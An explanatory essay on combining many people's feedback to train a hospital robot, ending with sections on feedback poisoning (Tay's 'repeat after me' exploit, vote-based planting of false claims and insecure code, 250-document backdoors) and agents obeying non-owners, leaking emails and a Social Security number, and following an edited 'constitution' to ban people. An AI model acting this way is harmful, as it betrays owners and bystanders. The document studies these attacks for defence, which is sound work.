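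Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies of the people present. User M loved roll calls, and the policy learned from M's feedback chose them 99% of the time. Cobot started more roll calls when M entered the room and returned to a more even mixture of actions when M left. M's persistent feedback gave Cobot a strong estimate of M's preferences, but it didn't give M control over what Cobot did when M was away.

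For most other users, the learned policy chose almost at random because they had given too little feedback to reveal a clear preference. A hospital robot would have the same difficulty with a first-time visitor. It could start from what earlier visitors said they preferred instead of acting partly at random near strangers.

### Giving each person the same total

The method for combining the policies came from *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000). Shelton warned that merging several people's rewards into one number can discard vital information. He imagined a home entertainment system with a feedback dial for each resident. A resident who habitually turns the dial twice as far as another should not get twice as much control over what everyone watches.

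Shelton's solution gives each person present the same total amount of effort, which the program spreads over the situations the agent may meet. It infers from past rewards which situations matter most to each person, then allocates their effort to serve their preferences as well as possible given everyone else's votes. The agent's policy is

π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation x, and the sums run over the people present. Person s puts effort αₛ(x) into situation x, and vₛ(x, a) is the share of their vote there that goes to action a. Each person's efforts add up to 1 across situations.

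Suppose the nurse mostly cares how the robot uses the lift. The program puts 0.7 of her effort there and 0.3 at a narrow corner, where she wants the robot to keep moving. The patient with the drip stand cares only about the corner and wants the robot to wait there, so the program puts all of the patient's effort there. The robot then waits at the corner with probability 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3), or about 77%, and does what the nurse wants at the lift.

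This can treat people more evenly than adding up their rewards. In one of Shelton's simulations, one source rewarded the agent for going round a loop on the left, and another rewarded it for going round a loop on the right. Adding the rewards would have led the agent to stay on one loop for ever, earning no reward from the other source. With Shelton's method, the agent chose a loop at random each time.

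But equal totals also don't account for differences in what people have at stake. A visitor who is mildly annoyed at the corner and indifferent everywhere else has as much influence there as the patient who might fall. Because the method avoids comparing one person's rewards with another's, it can't take into account that the patient has more to lose.

### Why satisfied users fell silent

Cobot's average reward fell during the five months, which would normally suggest that the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues thought people's tastes had changed, partly because the novelty wore off. User M and another dedicated trainer also gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked, apparently because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

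If a company weights people by how much feedback they have given recently, it will gradually lose the views of satisfied people and train the agent for those who still complain. Cobot's separate policies reduced this problem because what Cobot had learned about M still counted when M said nothing. But a hospital patient may also fall silent because she has given up using the corridor, so the company can't assume that old preferences still hold.

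Some people in the room also had more power than others, despite the equal shares. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a group of regulars who could tell Cobot to ignore a particular person for a time. This was meant to stop people from using Cobot to flood the room with text, but it presumably also let the regulars remove someone's influence on its training.

### People near the robot

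A robot moving through a building needs a rule for who is close enough to count. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, draw a circle around the robot and average the scores of the people inside it:

social reward = (1/M) × Σ λᵢRᵢ

M is the number of people in the circle, Rᵢ is person i's score and λᵢ is that person's weight. The score falls if the robot's speed differs from the person's, and by a further 1.1 if the robot enters their personal space. The researchers suggest that a designer could use λ, for example, to give more weight to people close to the robot.

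One robot was trained this way in simulation, where personal space varied from person to person and the robot had to infer it from how people moved. In 100 test runs, it violated personal space 34 times, while two versions trained to keep the same minimum distance from everyone did so 197 and 632 times. It had no collisions, and the other two versions had two each. However, patients in a corridor don't give a clear score at every moment, as the simulated people did.

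Averaging gives the patient with the drip stand less protection when undisturbed people are nearby. If she is alone with the robot and it enters her personal space, the penalty is 1.1. If ten undisturbed visitors are also in the circle, the penalty falls to 1.1 / 11, or 0.1, even though a crowded corridor is probably harder for her to walk along.

The designer could give the patient a weight of 11 in that situation, or add up the scores instead of averaging them. But with a sum, many small penalties in a busy corridor can outweigh the benefit of delivering anything, and the robot may learn to stay where it is. Neither method counts the patient behind the door, who is outside the circle.

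### Giving priority to the sickest patients

Designers can also decide in advance that some people should count more when a robot plans its route. SafeDQN, a 2021 navigation system for hospital emergency departments, steers a robot away from high-acuity patients, whose conditions are urgent and severe, because interrupting the staff treating them could be dangerous.

In *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues gave the robot a penalty of 0.30 for entering the area of a high-acuity patient and 0.15 for a low-acuity one. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.04 for an ordinary step. The researchers had spent several years on design work with emergency staff, but they don't explain why the penalty for disturbing a high-acuity patient should be twice the penalty for disturbing a low-acuity one.

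They tested SafeDQN only in simulation, on four maps and with two ways of measuring staff movement. They compared it with A* and Dijkstra, two standard methods for finding short paths, which don't account for acuity. SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer high-acuity penalties than either, but it often sent the robot past low-acuity patients instead. This shift was clearest on the fourth map when movement was measured by keypoint detection. The last two columns of the table below give averages over all eight combinations of map and movement measure, calculated from published figures rounded to one decimal place.

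| Method | High-acuity penalties, map 4 | Low-acuity penalties, map 4 | High-acuity penalties, average | Low-acuity penalties, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDQN | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| A* | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Dijkstra | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Compared with A*, SafeDQN incurred on average almost three more low-acuity penalties for each high-acuity penalty it avoided. That is a good trade if interrupting the treatment of a heart attack is at least three times as bad as driving past someone with a sprained ankle, which seems likely. But the designers weighted it as only twice as bad. By those weights, patients as a whole were no better off than with A*, although SafeDQN's total score, which includes other rewards and penalties, was higher.

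Emergency departments already make people with minor injuries wait, so many patients would probably accept some extra disturbance. Sending the robot past the same person on every trip is harder to justify. Limiting how often it may pass any one patient in an hour would spread the disturbance more evenly.

The larger problem is how SafeDQN decides who is in greatest need. It estimates acuity from video as

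acuity score = movement × people / (1 + patients)

where "movement" is the average speed of motion in the video, "people" is the largest number visible and "patients" is the number being treated in the department. The reasoning is that very sick patients tend to have more staff around them, and that those staff tend to move quickly.

This score measures the attention a patient is getting, which can differ from the attention the patient needs. Suppose there are ten patients. Six students on a slow teaching round, with a movement value of 0.5, produce a score of 3/11, or 0.27. One nurse working fast on a patient who has just collapsed, with a movement value of 2, produces 0.18. The robot would avoid the students and interrupt the nurse. A patient whom nobody has reached yet may get almost no protection, and scores could fall across a whole ward that is short of staff.

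The experiment could not detect such mistakes. Taylor and colleagues collected 689 YouTube clips, using search terms that included the names of medical television series. They classified each clip as high- or low-acuity by the number of people a program counted in it. The results therefore show that the robot can avoid busy teams, but not that the busiest teams are treating the sickest patients. A hospital could use the urgency ratings its staff already give patients, or let a nurse mark a room as closed to the robot.

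### The incentive to exaggerate

So far, the fifteen people have answered honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains why they might not. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot acts for a person but has to learn what that person wants. With one person, both have the same goal, so the person benefits from teaching the robot well. With several people, each wants the robot to serve them, but the robot serves some combination of their interests. The paper calls all these people principals, whether or not they may give the robot orders.

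If the robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, the fifteen scores favour route C. The nurse scored C at −0.4. If she reports −0.9 instead, C's total drops to −0.9 and route A wins with −0.8, which gives her a route she values at +0.6. One of the patients could respond by reporting −0.4 for A instead of −0.2, which would lower A's total to −1.0 and make C the winner again. Both exaggerate because they have learned that moderate answers lose, not because they want to sabotage the robot.

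The robot could instead choose the route that is best for whoever is worst off. This favours route A, whose lowest score is −0.2, compared with −0.9 for B and −0.4 for C. But a patient who prefers C can get it by reporting −0.5 for A. The rule that bars routes harmful to patients has the same weakness, because a patient can veto A by reporting −0.6 for it.

People can also exaggerate through what they do. Suppose two people show the robot how far to stay from the wall, and it copies the average. One shows it 0.6 metres. The other wants 1.0 metre, so she demonstrates 1.4 to bring the average to 1.0. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that finds such misleading demonstrations in a simulated grid. Honesty was the best strategy when the two people's preferences overlapped, but misleading the robot worked better when they wanted different things.

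No choice of weights can remove this incentive completely if more than one person counts. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting must let one person choose, limit the outcome to two options, or draw at random between rules of these kinds. Counting only the nurse would remove the incentive, because she has no reason to lie and nobody else's answer would matter. The hospital could also narrow the choice to two routes and hold a majority vote, but a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Between A and B, the short cut through the walking practice would win by 11 votes to 4, because ten visitors would each vote to avoid a loss of 0.1.

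Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people have less reason to mislead a robot if doing so has a downside for them. They analysed a vote among three people with three options. When voting had no other consequences, a third of possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly. The proportion fell to a ninth when each person also had to live with the option they had voted for, and this mattered to them as much as the result of the vote.

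This is an argument for giving more weight to how people walk than to how often they press a button, since a detour takes more effort than a press. However, a healthy visitor can fake a detour more easily than a patient can make a real one. A detour also shows which route someone prefers but not how strongly, and the first of the two papers proves that, with several people, knowing everyone's favourite is not always enough to find the best option overall.

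### Medians and other recent methods

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied training in which people compare pairs of an agent's actions and say which they prefer, as companies widely do for chatbots. They proved that one person who misreports can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But they also proved that a method under which nobody can gain by lying may, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best achievable benefit, where k is the number of people.

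They propose a compromise that makes lying nearly pointless:

1. The program estimates from each person's comparisons how much that person cares about each feature of the agent's behaviour, such as speed or distance.
2. It works out a range of plausible values around each estimate, since people answer only a limited number of questions.
3. For each feature, it takes the median across people, which is the middle value when all the values are in order.
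4. It considers every median that the ranges allow, and chooses the policy that does best if the least favourable one is true.

An extreme answer has little effect on a median, because raising the highest value doesn't change the middle one. Under certain assumptions, the most a person can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Quadrupling the comparisons would therefore halve the possible gain. This limit could be useful for nurses who answer questions every week, but it offers little assurance about a visitor who answers only one.

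Medians can also hide serious harm to a few people. If the hospital took the median of the fifteen scores for each route, A would get −0.1, while B and C would tie at 0. The visitor's 30 button presses would make no difference, but neither would the patients' scores of −0.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but the proof relies on the median coming close to the average. The two can be far apart in a corridor where a robot badly affects two people and hardly affects ten.

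Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another method, from 2024, that gradually shifts weight towards the most accurate person. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, but a patient who disagrees with everyone else about the corridor may be reporting her own experience accurately. Some researchers use payments to encourage honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues say these are often impractical. In a hospital, payments could also give wealthier patients more influence. A fixed budget of points, like the one in the 2026 study by Anthis and colleagues, limits exaggeration without payments, because nobody can demand the maximum for everything.

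### Choosing a route for the dressings

Since every rule has weaknesses, the hospital should try several and compare where their results differ. Route B does well only under rules that leave out the patients or let the larger number of visitors outweigh them, so the hospital can reasonably exclude it with a fixed limit on harm to patients. A physiotherapist could talk to the patients and then judge whether a route exceeds the limit, which would make exaggeration harder.

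The choice between A and C is closer and depends on the time of day. Adding up people's scores favours A when there are fewer than six visitors, so the robot could use the main corridor in the morning and the service lift during visiting hours. Cobot similarly changed its behaviour depending on who was in the room.

The fifteen scores also leave out the patient behind the door. If the slow route would lower her score by more than 0.4 because her dressings arrive late, and route A would not lower it at all, route A is the better choice even with all ten visitors present. The nurse could mark such deliveries as urgent, which would send the robot along the main corridor. A limit of three urgent deliveries per shift would give her a reason to save them for patients who need them.

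The panel should approve the weights, the cap and the limit on harm before the company uses them, and the company should record them with each version of the software. Otherwise the company could send the robot through the walking practice by changing one number, even if everyone's reactions stayed the same.

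## Protecting the training signal from hostile contributors

Recording the weights protects patients from quiet changes by the company, but someone in the corridor could get the same result by giving the robot false reactions. Feedback poisoning means giving feedback to make a learning system behave badly or serve the giver's own ends. The nurse who exaggerated her dislike of the slow route was doing a mild version of this. A visitor who presses "good" every time the robot frightens someone has worse intentions, but the software receives the same kind of signal from both people.

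### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system that hostile users trained to be abusive, though it is unclear how much training took place. Microsoft released Tay, which talked like an American teenager, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. According to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* (2025), Tay had more than 50,000 followers and 100,000 tweets on its first day. Within hours, some of Tay's tweets praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline.

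Microsoft had presented Tay as a system that learned, promising on the project's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). In its first statement after the trouble, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Peter Lee instead blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, and took responsibility for a "critical oversight". As PCWorld noted, he did not say how the attack worked.

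The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together how users probably manipulated Tay. Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since the morning, with little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first wrote that Tay absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them, but withdrew this claim the same day after finding no evidence for it. The blogger guessed that developers had written the command as a fixed rule and forgotten to remove it.

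That explanation doesn't cover every offensive reply. The same blogger, who had no access to Tay's code, found one about the comedian Ricky Gervais that no such command had prompted. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that Tay was designed to work users' text into its own replies and tweets. He doubted that "learning" was the right word for recording strings of words, cutting them up and reassembling them.

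So hostile users certainly got Tay to repeat abuse and may have got it to reuse some, but none of these accounts shows that they changed an underlying model. The difference affects how such a system can be repaired. If a child makes the hospital robot swear by typing into a function that reads text aloud, the company can remove the function. But if the child's button presses have changed the robot's policy, removing the button won't undo the change.

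There are clearer cases of a chatbot learning abuse, though on a much smaller scale. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. Judging by the logs, one particularly vitriolic person was responsible. Months of conversation with other people made the bot less racist but did not eliminate the problem.

### Helpers and trolls

Researchers at Meta later measured how much damage hostile contributors can do and how much of it software can prevent. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a program to classify chat messages as safe or unsafe. Paid workers had written the messages, about a tenth of which were unsafe. The researchers assigned them to simulated contributors, who each supplied about ten labelled messages. Each training set had only 200 messages.

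In the main test, half the contributors were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers then tested the program on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so that labelling every message safe would not give a low error. The average error was 4% when all the contributors were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

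The best defence filtered both contributors and messages:

1. The software divides the training messages into several parts, and trains a temporary classifier on all the parts except one.
2. The temporary classifier predicts the labels in the part left out. The software repeats this until every message has a prediction.
3. If too many of a contributor's labels disagree with the predictions, the software discards everything from that contributor.
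4. From the remaining contributors, it discards only the messages whose labels disagree. It then trains the final classifier on what is left.

This can work because the trolls made up half the contributors and were wrong 80% of the time, so only about 40% of all labels were wrong. The temporary classifiers therefore learned from mostly correct labels. If most labels were wrong, the same procedure would tend to throw out the helpers.

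The table gives the final error rates. In the last column, the trolls supplied only disguised abuse, which contains no obvious swear words, and always marked it safe.

| Defence | Helpers only | Half trolls, wrong 80% of the time | Half trolls, disguised abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Filter messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Filter contributors | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Filter both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
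| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering both cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of the trolls. Against disguised abuse, however, filtering raised the error from 21% with no defence to 28%. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse to counter the trolls' labels.

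The hospital could face a similar attack. Suppose a few people press "good" only when the robot passes close behind a patient who cannot see it. The software would treat this as an ordinary pass. The patient doesn't notice the robot and so gives no rating, which leaves no disagreement for a filter to detect.

In the main test, the filter removed 83% of the troll messages, but 46% of the messages it removed had correct labels. Losing those labels reduced accuracy only slightly in a set of 200 messages about abuse. The loss would matter more if the discarded labels came mostly from one group of people.

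### Trust in a message and in its author

Another of the methods that Ju and colleagues tested shows who is likely to lose. It gives each message a score that mixes trust in the message with trust in its author:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the temporary classifier assigns to the label the person chose, g is the average of f over the same person's other messages, and α sets the balance between f and g. The software drops messages that score below a threshold. With this filter, the error was 15% in the main troll test. It was 4% with helpers only, the same as without the filter.

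Suppose the hospital uses this score for ratings of its robot, with α at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. The porter rates one close pass "good", although the classifier gives "good" a probability of only 0.4. His other ratings have an average trust of 0.8, so his rating scores

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

and the software keeps it. A prankster gives the same pass the same rating, but his other ratings average 0.2. His score is 0.3, so the software drops it.

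Now suppose the patient with the drip stand rates every close pass "bad". Most of the other ratings come from healthy people who did not mind, so the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 0.2 each time, and her ratings score lower than the prankster's. She is consistent and honest, but the score measures agreement with other people, whose experience differs from hers.

A first-time visitor has no other ratings, so the designer has to choose a starting value for g. If g starts at 0.5, the porter's rating would score 0.45 if it came from a newcomer, and the software would drop it. If g starts at 0.8, the software would keep that rating, but it would also keep the prankster's whenever he passes for a newcomer.

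### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Simulated trolls behave as researchers tell them to, but Meta collected data on real ones through BlenderBot 3, a chat agent that adults in the United States could use on a public website. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for disliking it. In their paper *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. People who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, which supports judging messages partly by who sent them.

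Ju and colleagues tested their combined score on 527 of these messages, and it picked out the bad ones better than a method that looked at each message alone. However, the test didn't cover dishonest ratings, which are a different problem from rude messages.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) examined the ratings themselves. They classed about 26% of 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022 as adversarial because safety software had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. Paid reviewers then judged samples of the replies that users had rated.

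| What the user said about the reply | Reviewers called it good, standard conversations | Reviewers called it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 92% | 81% |
| Off topic | 39% | 36% |
| Nonsensical | 54% | 48% |
| Inappropriate | 44% | 50% |

Likes were less reliable in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, but complaints that a reply was off topic or made no sense matched the reviewers' opinions slightly more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine. A hospital that ignored everyone who swore at the robot would therefore lose useful complaints, such as one from a porter whose bed the robot had just blocked.

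The researchers also trained a program to predict whether paid reviewers would call a reply good. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time. Dropping users whose ratings often disagreed with the program's predictions raised its accuracy to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from the paid reviewers gave 88.8% accuracy, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%.

A much smaller set of labels from trusted reviewers helped far more than filtering the users did. But reviewers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which gave their labels an advantage. The result therefore shows that the program learned to predict reviewers' judgments, but not that reviewers knew better than users what a good reply was.

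### Planting a claim with votes

Ratings can change a model's factual claims as well as how polite it is. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) showed that one user's votes can teach a language model false claims that it then repeats to everyone. The attacker in the paper's scenario has an ordinary account and can write messages and vote on the replies. Because the model writes those replies, the attacker cannot put a sentence directly into the training data.

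He gets round this by steering the model into conversations where it makes the false claim only some of the time. He upvotes the false replies and downvotes the others. When the company next trains the model on its users' votes, the claim becomes more likely, even in conversations nothing like his. The method needs this variation because he can't upvote a reply the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives has little effect.

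Hillel and colleagues tested this on two open models with 7 billion parameters each, far smaller than today's leading chat agents. They report results mainly for one of them, Zephyr-7B. They simulated the votes and did not attack a live service. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Access | Chose it in multiple-choice tests | Produced it in open answers |
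|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Ordinary user | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| Facts about an invented animal | Direct access to training data | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

The 97% is an upper limit for someone who can edit the training data. Ordinary users succeeded much less often, especially when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 hostile examples in a set of 10,000, the model produced the planted claim in only 16% of open answers. With DPO, a different training method, the figures fell to 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. That effect looks a good deal weaker, though Hillel and colleagues describe it as comparable. Commercial services may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

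The insecure code is the most worrying result, because it appeared in 60% of open answers with only 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that moving a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it something new. A delivery robot's case is closer to the insecure code than to the invented animal, because the robot can already drive past people and wait. Hostile ratings would only have to change how often it does each.

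A company might not notice such an attack, because the poisoned models did about as well as before on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

### Why more honest data may not help

A small amount of hostile feedback can change a model's behavior even when most of the feedback is honest. In the financial news test, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time. By contrast, if a hundred people each score the robot and one of them lies, the lie moves the average score by at most 1% of the scale.

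Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in a model's initial training on large amounts of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Security researchers call this a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

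The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this did not protect them. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

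A simple version of the hospital robot shows how this can happen. Suppose its software keeps a separate estimate for each place, and moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards every new score. At a side door that few people use, the estimate for driving past without stopping is 0.50. A hostile visitor scores it 1 ten times in a row, after which the estimate is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result is the same whether the company has collected a thousand or a million scores in other places, although the visitor's share of all scores falls from about 1% to about 0.001%. Only honest scores about the side door protect the estimate there. If nine honest people score driving past it as 0 for every hostile score of 1, the estimate stays near 0.1.

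Language models don't store separate estimates like this, but Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The hostile examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't push back. A backdoor is an extreme case, because honest text almost never contains the secret phrase. Making a chatbot rude to everyone would be harder, because every polite conversation it learns from would push it the other way.

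For a company with a growing fleet, this means more data may not make the robots safer in rare situations. The company should check how much honest feedback it has for each kind of place and person, since it may have very little about some, such as patients with drip stands.

### Caps and false identities

Capping the number of votes counted from each account makes an attack harder. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need at least 20 accounts to submit the 200 hostile examples in the standard test. Because a few votes can be enough for an attack to succeed in a rare situation, the company should also cap how many votes one account can cast about a single place.

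But one person can open 20 accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Mythos 5 created fake accounts, which suggests that AI agents make this kind of attack easier.

Caps hurt honest people who have a lot to report. A patient who practises in the corridor six times a day will reach her limit long before a visitor does. If only two patients need the handrail, their combined contribution can't exceed two caps, however often the robot blocks it. Leaving a single report of serious harm at full strength, as suggested earlier, would help them, but it would also let each fake account submit one strong report.

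It is hard to tell whether two button presses by anonymous passers-by came from the same person. The robot could recognise faces, but that would be a large intrusion just to count presses. The software could instead accept at most one press a minute, but that would count a family of five pressing together as one person, and a determined prankster could still register 60 presses an hour.

Identity checks deal with false accounts more directly. Staff could scan their badges before rating the robot, and patients could scan their wristbands. This would not stop real people from coordinating, as Tay's attackers did, and it would discourage some honest people. For example, a cleaner who works for an outside contractor may not want to criticise the managers' new robot under her own name. A strict rule would also exclude visitors, who have no badges and already have the least say.

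As a compromise, reception could hand out single-use paper codes that aren't linked to names. A code shows that someone came to the hospital without showing who they were. An attacker who wanted 20 votes would have to collect 20 codes, and staff would probably notice. People who come in by another entrance would miss out unless the hospital offered codes there too.

### Delay and review

A system that learns immediately gives nobody time to spot an attack. BlenderBot 3's developers trained it in large batches rather than during conversations, which let them examine and filter the data first. Hammond mentioned similar fixes for Tay in 2016, including keeping newly learned material out of its public posts and having a person check what it wrote.

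The hospital holds recordings for 14 days so that people can ask for deletion, and staff could use that time to look for hostile ratings. Warning signs include a sudden burst of ratings at one spot, or many new contributors who all agree. Staff should also test the updated robot, since every rating in an attack can look ordinary by itself. General tests are not enough, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Staff should test the robot in the places where its behaviour has changed most, especially if only a few people's ratings caused the change.

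The company also needs to keep earlier versions of the model, because restoring one from before an attack is a quicker and more certain way to remove a backdoor than further training on clean text. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly, and by different amounts depending on how they had planted it.

Delay does the most harm to people who are in the hospital for a short time. A patient who stays six days will be home before her complaint changes anything. Staff can reduce this harm by acting on urgent complaints themselves before the ratings are reviewed, for example by moving the robot out of the corridor that afternoon.

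Reviewers can also mistake an honest minority for an organised attack. If five wheelchair users complain about the same door within an hour, they may have come from the same clinic. A reviewer should look at the door before deleting the complaints. If the ratings are anonymous, the reviewer can't ask people what they meant, so visiting the place is often the only check.

### Trusted reference data

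Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital should collect a smaller set of ratings from people it has reason to trust. It could ask a physiotherapist, a porter and several patients to judge the same 500 recorded encounters, with faces obscured. The software could learn mainly from these ratings and use them to check everyone else's.

Which ratings the software keeps then depends on who is in the trusted group. If only healthy staff judge the recordings, the software will go on treating the walking patient's complaints as errors. If patients also judge them, the classifier might learn to give "bad" a probability of 0.7 when the robot passes close to someone with a drip stand. Her complaints would then score 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the software would keep them.

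How the group handles disagreements also matters. Xu and colleagues tested their program only on replies where all three reviewers agreed. This makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out cases on which honest people differ. If the physiotherapist and the porter disagree about an encounter, the hospital should record both judgements and find out why they differ, because an average would hide the patient's problem.

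Passers-by can benefit without rating anything, because the recordings include them. But the people judging those recordings may guess wrongly about how an encounter felt. A trusted group can also be attacked. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often buy training data from outside contractors, whom hostile people could infiltrate.

### Removing the gain from lying

The defences so far try to catch or limit false feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead designed their median rule to remove most of what contributors gain by lying. Their small example of the problem fits the corridor well.

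Suppose the robot can pass people carefully or fast. Passing carefully gives 0.5 units of speed and 0.5 of space. Passing fast gives 0.75 of speed and no space. The nurse values only speed and the patient values only space, each at 1 per unit. The software adds up their benefits and picks the option with the larger total.

| What the nurse reports | Total for passing carefully | Total for passing fast | Choice | The nurse's real benefit |
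|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: speed 1, space 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Carefully | 0.5 |
| A lie: speed 1, space −1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Fast | 0.75 |

The nurse gains by pretending to dislike something she doesn't care about. Under the median rule, she could not gain this way if a second patient took part who shared the first patient's views. The three people's values for space would be 0, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. If the nurse changed her 0 to −1, the median would still be 1.

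However, the median for speed is 0, since the three values are 1, 0 and 0. The nurse told the truth about speed, but this had no effect on the result because she was outnumbered. As in the choice of routes, the rule protects the majority from a liar by giving anyone in a small minority almost no influence, whether they lie or not.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the robot can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately. That may be reasonable for beep volume and light brightness. But in a narrow corridor the robot often has to slow down to leave more space, so the guarantee may not hold for the most important choice, how to trade speed against space.

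False identities also defeat the rule. If three people report honestly, someone using four fake accounts has a majority and can set the median anywhere. Removing the incentive to lie doesn't help against someone who honestly wants the robot to frighten people, because the rule would count that preference like any other.

This scheme works poorly for anonymous passers-by, who may answer only once. The hospital could treat them all as a single contributor. They would then have some influence, but a child and a wheelchair user would share one set of values with everyone else who walked through.

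### Matching the defence to the damage

Because every defence shuts out some honest people, the hospital should use the strictest ones only where a successful attack would do serious harm. Ratings from unidentified people could still adjust minor settings in one building, such as how loudly the robot beeps, with a weekly limit on how far each setting can move. A prankster might make the robot slightly annoying, but staff could reset it.

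Any change that would make the robot drive faster or pass closer to people should need support from the trusted group, including its patients, and a test before release. The company should apply the same rule to everything it adds to its fleet's shared model, since one successful attack there could reach every hospital. A request for more caution can go straight to a staff member, who can check whether it is reasonable.

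The company should also report whose ratings its filters discard. If the filters discard 5% of nurses' ratings but 30% of ratings from patients learning to walk, trolling is unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital should then restore the patients' ratings and have the trusted group judge the encounters those patients complained about.

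## Handling people who exploit or obstruct a working agent

Poisoned ratings change an agent only when the company trains on them. A visitor who stands in front of the hospital robot, or tells it that the ward has a new rule, affects it immediately. If the software stores the rule or scores the blocked encounter, the effect can continue after the visitor leaves.

### Orders from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of chat agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, files it could edit, a lasting memory and access to chat channels it shared with other people. Some agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and the others on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Researchers who dealt with someone else's agent, whom the paper calls non-owners, had no authority over it.

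The agents still did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request did not look openly harmful. They listed, created and transferred files for non-owners even when this did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. The agent sent the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine emails. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. A hospital robot could make a similar mistake by refusing to name the patient in room 12 but telling a visitor which drugs it is delivering there.

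One non-owner, a researcher, also changed how an agent called Ash behaved later. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the date, Ash followed the new text and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the researcher had put them on a list of banned members.

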